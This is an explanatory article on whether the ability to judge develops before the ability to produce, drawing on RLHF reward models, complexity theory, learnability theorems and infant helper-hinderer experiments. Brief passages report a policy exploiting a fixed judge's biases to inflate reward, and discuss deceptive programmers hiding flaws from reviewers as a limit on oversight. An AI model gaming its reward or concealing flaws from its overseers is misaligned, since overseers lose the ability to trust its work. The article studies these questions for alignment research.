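# Does the Ability to Judge Develop Before the Ability to Produce? Evidence from Humans and Machines

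## The claim that judging comes before doing

Evaluative competence is the ability to tell better outcomes, actions or answers from worse ones when presented with them. Productive competence is the ability to bring about good outcomes, perform good actions or give good answers. Psychologists have compared the two in infants and young children, linguists have compared what children understand with what they say, and machine-learning researchers now compare the two abilities in neural networks. The comparison also matters in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. In a May 2024 blog post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that judging is the easier and more robust ability in both machines and people. Millidge wrote that the ability to assess situations for value arises "much earlier and robustly" in human development than the ability to steer outcomes.

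Millidge's starting point was a remark in a technical report on training chatbots, and the remark takes some vocabulary to follow.

### Policies, reward models and human feedback

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next. Formally, it is a function that gives each situation a probability distribution over possible actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the policy is a rule such as "on below 70°F". The thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and by trial and error it learns a rule that earns more points. In a chatbot, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the whole reply is the action.

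Nobody can write down a rule for scoring how good a reply is, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to learn one from people's comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare the model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output those people would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

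The usual reward model assigns each reply a number, r, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the model assigns high probability to the choices people made. Since only differences count, a high score does not mean that a reply is correct, and the better of two wrong answers still gets the higher score. Lambert points out that RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a language model. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, they increasingly reward correctness directly.

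Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, described an "online" form of this training, in which the policy keeps writing new replies and is trained on new comparisons of them. Open-source projects usually cannot afford to pay people to make comparisons in every round, so a model trained on existing public comparisons made them instead. Earlier work had found that such models improve policies. Dong and colleagues conjectured that this is because the reward model "usually generalizes better than the policy", the remark that caught Millidge's attention. Alongside it, they described a case in which a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters had guided a chatbot to a 26.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot replies. This shows that a small judge can be useful, but the finished chatbot's win rate does not establish how well the judge or the policy generalizes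 to unfamiliar material.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model to learn from a user what to achieve, and separately training a policy to learn by trial and error how to achieve it. They assumed that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. If so, people can train systems to do tasks that people cannot do themselves, then use those systems to help evaluate harder work.

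That assumption concerns the human supervisor, whereas Millidge's claim is about the learner. If a system's sense of good and bad develops before its ability to act, and holds up better in new circumstances, the system would already have working judgment by the time it became powerful. But if its ability to act generalizes further, it could be effective in situations where its judgment no longer guides it properly. Researchers who hold that capabilities generalize further than alignment fear this outcome.

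### Millidge's five arguments

Millidge argued that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the systems they guide, that some are no more than a single layer on top of a large network, and that developers rarely focus serious effort on them. Millidge added that language models already seem to judge whether situations are ethical about as well as people do.

The point about size is only half right, because the added layer is tiny but sits on a full network. Dong and colleagues built their own reward model by replacing the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter language model, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that reward models are commonly at least as complex as the policy. Swamy and Choudhury's group still ended up fairly close to Millidge, with a better version of the argument that does not depend on counting parameters.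 Passing comparisons through a reward model can only lose information, and they proved that under idealized assumptions it leads to the same policy as training on the comparisons directly. In practice, however, using a reward model usually works better. They tested several explanations on a summarization task and found most support for the idea that, on problems where checking is easier than producing, the rule for judging is simpler to learn, even when both networks have the same architecture.

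The next argument is that uncertainty is easier for a judge to handle than for an agent. A judge that is unsure about something can assume it is bad, which is generally good enough for safety. An agent that is unsure how to reach a goal has no such default, because it has to explore in the right places. This argument seems correct about the consequences of mistakes, but it is weak evidence about competence. A judge that rejects everything unfamiliar can be safe without being able to tell good unfamiliar things from bad ones, and it still has to notice when something is unfamiliar.

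Millidge also appealed to complexity theory, where checking a proof is believed to be much easier than finding one.

The fourth argument concerns adults. Millidge suggested that most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, that very few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, and that far more people criticize than create. Millidge offered this as common observation, without data, and the argument has two weaknesses. Not knowing what one wants looks like a failure of evaluation, so the first cause arguably counts against the argument. And people who mistake a bad outcome for a good one will often not report a problem, so such errors are easy to undercount.

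The last of the five arguments comes from child development. Young children know what they want and notice when things go wrong, even in new situations, but they are much worse at making what they want happen. Millidge cited no experiments for this argument, but psychologists can test it more directly than the other four, by studying children of known ages.

Millidge acknowledged that a policy trained hard against a reward model may find replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly. This happened in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a study of training on tasks such as creative writing. The reward from a fixed judge with a fixed scoring guide rose almost to its maximum while the model shifted from writing better to exploiting the judge's biases. A judge can therefore do well on ordinary examples but badly on examples selected for their high scores.

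### Earlier, easier, more robust

These arguments mix three different claims: that judging appears earlier than doing, that it is easier at any given time, and that it is more reliable in new situations. One can be true when another is false. For example, an infant might show a preference at six months that disappears when the experimenter changes the puppets, so the ability would be early but fragile.

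If judging develops earlier than producing, the same children, followed over months, should be able to pick the better of two outcomes before they can produce it. Children who produce a form correctly while still choosing at random between it and a wrong form would be evidence against the claim. Researchers can run a similar test on a network by saving copies of it during training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) saved copies of small language models every 100 steps for the first 2,000 steps and tested each copy on pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A copy that favored the acceptable sentences but still wrote ungrammatical text would fit the claim that judging comes first.

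Findings are mixed on whether judging is easier than producing at a given point in development. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a model compared several of its own outputs and picked one. Its picks won more than half of their comparisons even when it had only two outputs to choose from. The win rate rose with the number of outputs, and the gain was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. The models evidently recognized better work than they produced on a single try. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), however, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its own answers had limited success, and using the resulting judge to guide further training brought no improvement. The main experiments in that paper relied on a judge with 32 billion parameters. A much larger judge may help because it has more knowledge, regardless of whether judging is easier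 than producing.

"Easier" may also just mean less work, and Leike and colleagues allowed for labor and effort as measures. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on OpenAI's strategy, Leike later gave the example of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes perhaps 12 in total, yet review committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Reviewing does take far less labor, but the agreement rate is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 63% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

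Testing the claim about robustness requires a judge and a producer that have learned from the same data and are then tested on something new. The claim gains support if the judge's accuracy falls less than the quality of the producer's work. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made a related comparison between two kinds of judge built from the same language models and the same data. An explicit reward model has an extra layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of a reply. An implicit reward model scores a reply by how much more probable it has become since training began. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated replies, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A judge's robustness therefore depends on how the judge works and what has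 changed. The paper did not compare either judge with a producer, so it does not show whether judging is more robust than producing.

### Five things called evaluation

Researchers also measure quite different abilities under the heading of evaluation.

| Kind | What the learner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring | Favors one thing over another | An infant reaches for one of two puppets |
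| Discriminating | Responds differently to two things | A language model gives the acceptable sentence of a pair a higher probability |
| Understanding | Grasps what a word or event means | A toddler looks at the ball on hearing "ball" |
| Stating a rule | Puts the standard into words | A child explains how to sort a set of cards |
| Verifying | Checks an answer against a standard of correctness | A model marks a solution to a math problem as right or wrong |

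A father at a school concert hears that the violin is flat, so he can discriminate. He would still rather listen to this performance than to a flawless recording, because the violinist is his daughter. He does not understand the choir's Italian words. He cannot explain what makes a note flat, and because he does not read music, he cannot verify that the notes match the score. The question of whether he is "able to evaluate" the performance before he is able to play the violin therefore has no single answer.

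Millidge's arguments draw on several of these abilities. The young child who knows what it wants is preferring, the mathematician who checks a proof is verifying, and a reward model is predicting what other people prefer. Lambert further separates reward models that learn from preferences from those that learn from labels of "correct" and "incorrect". The sentence-pair test is also difficult to place because it takes the model's judgment from the same probabilities that the model uses to write, which makes it closer to production than a child's pointing is.

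A fair test compares judging and producing on the same content and in the same learner, which many everyday examples do not do. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. These examples suit Leike's purpose of showing that people might supervise machines more skilled than themselves. But the spectator and the player are different people, and telling who is winning takes different knowledge from playing. Leike also listed exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and rewriting a piece of code may be easier than finding a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden in it.

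Razin and colleagues came much closer to a fair test. They trained a language model with one billion parameters on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. In 99.3% of new cases, the model scored an ordering of the points that formed such a cycle higher than one that did not. It never produced a cycle when asked for one, even for the graphs it had trained on.

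This is possible because of how the model scores answers. The model was an implicit judge, so its score for an answer depends on the ratio between the answer's probability now and its probability before training. Suppose training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion and leaves the wrong answers' probabilities unchanged. The correct answer is now a thousand times more probable than it was, so it easily outscores the others, but the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that a model can learn to verify in this way without learning to generate.

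They chose the task because computer scientists expect a gap between judging and producing on it, so the result shows that the ability to judge can far exceed the ability to produce, but not how often it does. The two halves of the test also differ in format. A judge choosing between two orderings is right half the time by guessing, while a producer has more than 3.6 million orderings to choose from for a graph with ten points. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for whatever a test requires beyond the knowledge it is meant to measure, such as memory, motor control or choosing among many options. A child who points at one of two pictures faces fewer of these demands than a child who has to find a word and pronounce it, even if both know the same thing.

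## What mathematics says about judging and generating

Complexity theory is the study of how much work a computer needs to solve a problem. Millidge's appeal to it rests on a class of problems called NP. One such problem is to find numbers among 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 55 that add up to exactly 100. Finding them takes some trial and error, but checking the answer 14 + 31 + 55 takes only two additions.

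A list of six numbers allows only 64 selections, so a person could try them all. Each extra number doubles the count. With 60 numbers there are over a billion billion selections, and a computer testing a billion per second would need more than 36 years to try them all, while checking one selection would still take at most 59 additions. One faster method splits the list in half and matches up partial sums, which cuts the work to a few billion steps. But if the numbers are large, the work still doubles with every two numbers added to the list.

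NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that lets a computer confirm it quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer can confirm a "yes" by working out the answer itself. Whether the two classes are the same has been an open question since 1971. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody had proved it by late November 2026, according to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026), an account of a public attempt by a fleet of AI agents.

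Being able to check an answer quickly does not guarantee being able to find one quickly, because each check covers only one candidate. Learning that a selection of numbers adds up to 97 instead of the target gives little guidance about what to try next. Other problems, such as finding a route between two stations, have quick methods for both searching and checking. Checking helps most when the producer already finds the answer fairly often. The generation-verification gap, which is the gain a model gets from judging its own outputs, therefore also depends on how good those outputs are.

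Even for problems in NP, only some kinds of judgment are easy. When no selection adds up to the target, nobody knows of short evidence that would always prove it. Comparing two delivery routes only requires adding up distances, but confirming that a route is the shortest possible requires ruling out all the others. A judge may therefore be able to tell which of two answers is better without being able to tell whether either is the best possible.

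### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are hard to solve, but that does not show that checking is easier than solving in general.

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. It is trivial to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

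Other researchers replied that a judge only has to assess the particular outputs presented. Someone who asks for a halting program and receives one that prints "hello" can approve it immediately. If they receive a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only when it finds one, they can reject it and ask for one that is easier to check. The example would then matter only if some particular program were easier to write than to check. One reply compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The maker can build a twelve-inch pile. A judge given a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to measure it, but could ask for a taller one instead.

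Wentworth answered that this works less well when someone may be trying to fool the judge. A deceptive programmer would avoid borderline cases and submit something that looked fine. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure, because the author can stick to methods they understand, while the judge has to consider every possible attack. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem.

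The other side accepted that hidden flaws can be hard to find, but argued that they are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out. A person who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by carrying out the attack, so a judge with good assistants may only need to check the specific flaws they report. Wentworth doubted that this would always be enough, because people who miss a well-hidden flaw don't know they missed it, which makes a lack of known examples weak evidence, and because juries often fail to tell which lawyer's argument is sound. One critic replied that the truth about software can come out later, so people can look for flaws that remain hard to recognize even after an explanation. In the entries this critic had examined from a contest for deceptive code, laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out.

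The halting example shows that checking is not always easier than producing. It applies much less to a judge who may reject unclear work, since that judge only has to recognize clear cases, though they will reject some good work as a result. A judge who must rule correctly on everything, including items chosen by an opponent, has a much harder task than a producer who can choose what to make.

### When the judge has to learn the standard

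In the number puzzle, the judge already knows the standard, because the target is 100 and anyone can add. Children and neural networks often have to learn the standard from examples. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) studies a learning problem in which a learner can acquire one ability without the other. The learner receives random draws from an unknown probability distribution over strings of zeros and ones, and is told only which family the distribution belongs to. In a reasonable amount of time, it has to closely approximate the distribution with either a generator, which takes random bits and outputs strings with the right frequencies, or an evaluator, which takes a string and outputs its probability.

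"Evaluate" here means computing a probability, not judging goodness. A common string may be bad and a rare one excellent. Kearns and colleagues measured the distance between the true distribution D and the approximation D̂ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(D‖D̂) = Σ D(y) log₂ [D(y) / D̂(y)]

The sum runs over all strings y. It gives the average number of extra bits needed to store draws from D with a code designed for D̂, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Learning is "efficient" if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the string length, the required accuracy and the required confidence.

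*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) explains that, with unlimited time, a generator can be converted into an evaluator and vice versa. Running the generator on every possible sequence of random bits and counting how often a given string appears gives that string's probability. In the other direction, the evaluator's probabilities can be used to draw samples. For long strings, however, these conversions generally take far too long. The two forms can therefore contain the same information but differ greatly in how much computation a particular task requires.

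One family of distributions that Kearns and colleagues studied comes from simple circuits. The circuit starts with random bits that the learner cannot see, and each visible bit is 1 if at least one of a fixed few hidden bits is 1. A visible bit that depends on three hidden bits is therefore 0 only when all three are 0, which happens one time in eight. Suppose two such visible bits are both 0 in one draw out of 32. Since 32 is 2⁵, they depend on five hidden bits between them, so they must share one. By working out overlaps like this, the learner can reconstruct the circuit exactly and generate perfect new draws.

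Even when the complete circuit is known, computing the probability of a given string can be infeasible, because it requires counting the settings of the hidden bits that produce the string. Kearns and colleagues proved that when visible bits can depend on three or more hidden bits, computing this probability is at least as hard as any problem in #P, a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. If they are right, this family has no efficient evaluator to learn. But if each visible bit instead records whether an odd number of its hidden bits are 1, an efficient algorithm can learn both a generator and an evaluator.

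In the other example, each draw is a number that hides the result of a biased coin flip. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and call a number a "square" if it is the remainder when some perfect square is divided by N. Each draw is a square with some unknown probability and otherwise a non-square. Multiplying a draw by a random square and taking the remainder gives a new number of the same kind. The learner can therefore generate new numbers in almost the right proportions from its stored draws, without knowing which are squares. Learning an evaluator is infeasible if no efficient program can distinguish the squares from the non-squares used here without the secret primes. Cryptographers assume this is true of ordinary computers, although a large quantum computer could distinguish them.

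Judging can also be easier than generating. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996), Naor constructed a family of distributions for which an evaluator can be learned efficiently but finding a good generator is infeasible. As Tewari describes it, anyone can compute the probability of an outcome from public information, but generating new valid outcomes requires inverting a cryptographic function. Cryptographers believe this is intractable without a secret key. Similarly, anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the key can make one.

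These results do not directly show anything about chatbots. Tewari notes that autoregressive models, the type behind most language models, can both generate text and compute its probability. Both tasks are computationally feasible for these models, but a high probability does not mean that a text is good.

### Learning to appreciate and learning to create

*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) compares production with something closer to ordinary judgment. In "learning to appreciate", an algorithm receives examples labeled by a hidden rule, such as pieces of music that Alice does or does not enjoy, and has to predict the labels of new ones. In "learning to create", it receives unlabeled examples, such as pieces by Beethoven, and has to generate more from roughly the same distribution.

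Xiao proved that an efficient algorithm for learning to create across a very broad class of processes would yield an efficient algorithm for learning to appreciate across an equally broad class of rules. The theorem requires the examples to come from a source that a computer can efficiently simulate. Creating is therefore at least as hard as appreciating for an algorithm that has to handle the whole class. This is probably the best mathematical support for Millidge's general direction, but the two could still be equally hard, and the theorem does not apply to each kind of content separately.

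Xiao showed that the order can be reversed for particular families under standard cryptographic assumptions. One example again uses squares and non-squares. The producer has to generate correctly labelled numbers, and it can choose each label first. For a "square", it squares a random number. For a "non-square", with suitable choices of N, it squares a random number and multiplies by −1. The judge receives only the finished number and has to work out the label. Likewise, a teacher can write a factoring exercise by multiplying two primes, which the student then has to recover. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) presents another such family, in which an algorithm can efficiently generate correct examples of a function that no efficient algorithm can learn.

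A producer can also succeed by producing only what it is sure is correct. Tewari describes a model by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in which an opponent picks a secret infinite set from a known collection and reveals its members one by one. The learner succeeds if, after some point, everything it generates is a new member of the set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a learner can do this for any collection whose sets can be listed one after another. But identifying the secret set is impossible for most interesting collections.

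For example, suppose the secret set is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some lowest number upward. After seeing any finite list of members, the learner cannot tell whether there is a lowest number, so it may not know whether −1,000,000 belongs to the set. But it can always name a number larger than any it has seen, and that number will belong to the set. The learner can therefore produce members without error even though it cannot reliably judge membership, although what it produces is very narrow.

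Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, ruled out this narrow strategy by requiring the learner's outputs to match the whole range of valid ones. They still found gaps in both directions. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), there is a family for which learning to generate valid strings is efficient, but learning to classify strings is hard when an opponent chooses them. Learning to classify randomly chosen strings from the underlying family is efficient, so much of the difficulty of judging comes from who picks the cases, as in the argument over halting programs.

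They also used digital signatures to construct a family for which an algorithm can efficiently learn to classify strings as valid or invalid, but no efficient algorithm can learn to generate the full range of valid strings. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, which can learn from information about both valid and invalid strings, while the generator receives only valid examples.

These theorems therefore show that the gap between judging and producing depends on the class of problems and on what counts as success. They do not show which ability a particular child or network acquires first, because they concern whether an efficient learning algorithm exists. A learner capable of acquiring both could acquire either one first.

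### The same knowledge in two tests

Researchers can directly observe which ability develops first, but their test results can mislead. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's knowledge from the way a test measures it, explains how they can do so.

A child sees a picture of a heron and has to choose the right word for it. The model assigns each word a number for how well it seems to the child to fit. These numbers vary with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for wrong words and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for the right word. The larger d′ is, the better the child knows the word. The child chooses the word with the highest number.

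If there are m words to choose from, the probability of a correct choice is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where the integral runs over all values of x. The term φ(x − d′) is the probability density for the right word having fit x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single wrong word has a fit below x. Raising Φ(x) to the power m − 1 gives the chance that all the wrong words fall below x. With only two words, the formula simplifies to Φ(d′/√2).

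Suppose the child knows the word only weakly, with d′ = 1. The child picks the right word about 76% of the time when choosing between two words, but only about 2% of the time when choosing from 1,000, which is more like having to come up with the word. The child knows the word equally well in both tests. The second is harder because any of the 999 wrong words could seem right by chance, and the best-fitting one typically scores about 3.2, while the right word scores 1 on average.

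| Strength of knowledge (d′) | Correct with 2 words | Correct with 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 76% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 41% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 76% |

A gap between scores on two tests therefore need not mean that there are two abilities. It can also make one ability seem to develop before another. Suppose d′ rises steadily from 0 to 4 over two years, and researchers credit a child with an ability once the child scores 76% on the test for it. The child would pass the two-word test after six months and the 1,000-word test after two years. Researchers might conclude that judging develops eighteen months before producing, even though only one kind of knowledge has been growing.

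Comparing d′ instead of raw scores can reverse a conclusion. If a child chooses correctly between two words 76% of the time but produces the right word from 1,000 only 12% of the time, the raw score is higher for judging. But d′ is 1 for judging and 2 for producing, so the child showed stronger knowledge when producing.

The model treats all wrong words as equally poor fits and their scores as independent, and it leaves out the work of pronouncing a word. But it gives researchers a baseline. If a child with a d′ of 1 produced the right word only once in 200 attempts, when the model predicts about once in 60, the number of options would not fully explain the gap between judging and producing. Difficulty with pronunciation would be another possible cause.

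## Experiments on infants' preference for helpers

Infants cannot point to the right word or explain a choice, so psychologists record what they look at or reach for. In a helper-hinderer task, an infant watches a short play in which one character helps a third and another hinders it, then chooses between the helper and the hinderer. If infants favor the helper months before they can help anyone themselves, that would support Millidge's claim that judging comes first.

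### The climber and the hill

The best-known version of the task comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested infants aged six and ten months. Hamlin described it in detail in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015). The "climber", a red wooden circle with large plastic eyes, moves easily up a gentle slope and then tries to climb a steep one. It gets a third of the way up on its first attempt and two-thirds on its second. It slows down as it climbs and speeds up as it falls back, as though struggling against gravity. The researchers fixed its pupils so that it always looked uphill.

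On the third attempt, the helper comes from below and bumps the climber twice, pushing it to the top, where the climber bounces up and down for several seconds. In alternating events, the hinderer instead comes from above and bumps the climber down twice, and the climber rolls end over end to the bottom. The helper was a blue square for some infants and a yellow triangle for others, so a preference for one shape or color could not explain the results.

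The events repeat until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation, or has seen 14 events. The infant counts as habituated when its looking time over three events in a row falls below half of what it was over the first three. An experimenter who does not know which character helped then offers the infant both characters while the parent's eyes are closed. The first one the infant looks at and touches counts as its choice.

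HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* reported that all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. If infants chose at random, all 12 six-month-olds would pick the helper in only about one in 4,000 experiments. However, several laboratories have since failed to reproduce the preference.

Infants might choose the helper because they like it or because they dislike the hinderer. To find out which, the researchers had other infants choose between a neutral character and either the helper or the hinderer. The neutral character moved along the hill without touching the climber. At both ages, nearly all infants preferred the helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer.

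Another control tested whether infants simply like characters that push things upward. The researchers replaced the climber with a red circle that had no eyes and never moved by itself. One character pushed it up the hill and the other pushed it down, and infants chose the two characters equally often.

The study also measured how long infants looked when the climber approached one of the two characters. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, which suggests that this surprised them. Six-month-olds looked for about the same time in both cases. They chose the helper themselves but showed no sign of expecting the climber to do the same.

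Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that the capacity to evaluate others by their social behavior is "universal and unlearned". That goes well beyond their evidence. Their main experiment included 28 infants, and even the youngest had had six months to learn.

### Boxes, balls and three-month-olds

In *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others* (2011), Hamlin and Wynn replaced the hill with two other stories. In one, a puppet tries to open a box to get a toy. A second puppet helps lift the lid, and a third forces it shut. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports that 75% of nine-month-olds in the original study chose the helper.

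In the ball scenario, a puppet drops its ball. A second puppet gives it back, and a third runs off with it. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports that 10 of 12 infants in one of the 2011 tests preferred the helper. Five-month-olds reached for the helper, and three-month-olds looked at it longer.

Three-month-olds cannot reliably reach for objects, so researchers rely on where they look. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had already tested this age group with the hill scene in *Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations* (2010). After habituation, an experimenter held up two characters for 30 seconds. Each row of the table shows a separate group of 12 infants.

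| Characters compared | Average looking time | Infants who looked longer at the first |
|---|---|---|
| Helper and hinderer | 13.1 s and 6.2 s | 10 of 12 |
| Characters that pushed a lifeless circle up and down | 7.9 s and 10.9 s | 5 of 12 |
| Neutral character and hinderer | 12.3 s and 2.9 s | 10 of 12 |
| Helper and neutral character | 8.2 s and 8.6 s | 6 of 12 |

Hamlin and colleagues concluded that three-month-olds avoid hinderers but are not yet drawn to helpers. The looking times support this, but the counts in the last two rows, 10 of 12 and 6 of 12, did not differ significantly. If the conclusion is right, the apparent preference for helpers at three months comes from an aversion to hinderers.

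### Helping or bouncing?

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf, Imuta and colleagues, 2012) offered a simpler explanation. The climber collides with both the helper and the hinderer, but it bounces only after the helper's push. If infants' liking for bouncing outweighs their dislike of collisions, they would favor the helper over the neutral character, which is linked to neither, and the neutral character over the hinderer, without understanding help. The control with the lifeless circle cannot rule this out, because a circle that never moves by itself does not bounce.

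The researchers first removed the climber's bouncing and offered ten-month-olds a choice between the helper and a neutral character. Seven of eight chose the neutral character, as the collision explanation predicts. The researchers then showed each of three groups of 16 ten-month-olds a different version of the helping and hindering events. When the climber bounced at the top after the helper's push, 12 of the 16 infants chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom after the hinderer's push, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, eight chose the helper and eight chose the hinderer.

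Scarf and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. By the more usual two-tailed test, 12 of 16 is not quite significant. The comparison between groups is stronger, because moving the bounce from top to bottom cut the number choosing the helper from 12 to 4, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 80 experiments.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the new shows had obscured the climber's goal. Its pupils were loose, so gravity made it look downhill much of the time. It also moved at a steady speed instead of appearing to struggle, kept rising between the helper's bumps, and started down before the hinderer touched it. Infants who did not realize the climber wanted to reach the top would have no reason to see the pushes as helping or hindering it.

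Hamlin tested whether infants aged 6 to 11 months respond to the climber's goal or to its bouncing. One group watched the 2007 videos, and another watched Scarf and colleagues' videos, in which the climber bounces at the top. Two further groups watched new videos that separated the climber's gaze from its bouncing. If infants respond to the goal, they should prefer the helper only when the climber looks uphill, whereas if they respond to bouncing, they should prefer it only when the climber bounces.

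| Videos | Climber's eyes | Bounce at the top | Goal explanation predicts | Bouncing explanation predicts | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 study | Fixed uphill | Yes | Helper | Helper | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Yes | No preference | Helper | 9 of 24 |
| New, no bounce | Fixed uphill | No | Helper | No preference | 19 of 25 |
| New, loose eyes | Loose | Yes | No preference | Helper | 12 of 25 |

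The goal explanation predicted all four results. Infants preferred the helper even when there was no bouncing, and bouncing alone did not make them prefer it. The new videos also kept the climber's struggling movements the same, so the climber's speed cannot explain the difference between those two groups.

But this does not explain why Scarf and colleagues' infants chose the hinderer when the climber bounced at the bottom. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had suggested that infants who could not identify a goal chose based on the bouncing instead. If so, the infants who saw loose eyes and a bounce at the top should have chosen the helper, yet only 21 of 49 did. The two laboratories also got different results from what was meant to be the same show. In one, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper, and in the other, 9 of 24 did. Scarf and colleagues performed the show live for ten-month-olds, while Hamlin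 showed videos to infants of a wider age range.

A more direct test would show a climber that looks uphill throughout but bounces at the bottom after the hinderer pushes it down. Infants should prefer the helper if they are responding to the climber's goal, and the hinderer if they are responding to the bouncing. Neither paper included this combination. Infants might also like a character that moves the climber in the direction the climber is facing, which would fit Hamlin's results even if infants don't understand what the climber wants.

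The box and ball stories do not involve a climber bouncing at the top of a hill, which supports the goal explanation. Scarf and colleagues replied that other striking events in those stories might drive infants' choices, but they did not test this.

### Newborns

In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Italy. Each baby watched two looping animations of faceless gray balls, shown side by side, in two one-minute trials. The animations swapped sides between trials.

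In the first experiment, one ball either approached another and stopped beside it or started toward it and then backed away. In the second, which used a simplified hill, a ball halfway up the slope twice moved upward and slipped back, and then a second ball pushed it to the top or the bottom. In the non-social versions, the ball that was approached or pushed never moved by itself.

The third experiment repeated the social version of the second with a new group of babies, using a plan the researchers had registered in advance. They had hoped to repeat the non-social version too, but the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns.

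| Experiment and version | Average time looking at approach or helping | Average time looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, social | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 1, non-social | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| 2, social | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 2, non-social | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| 3, social | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

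The researchers excluded 13 babies from the first experiment, nine from the second and five from the third. Seventeen of these 27 had spent more than 85% of their looking time on one side of the screen, so their looking times reveal little about which animation they preferred. The researchers had set this 85% cutoff before analyzing the data.

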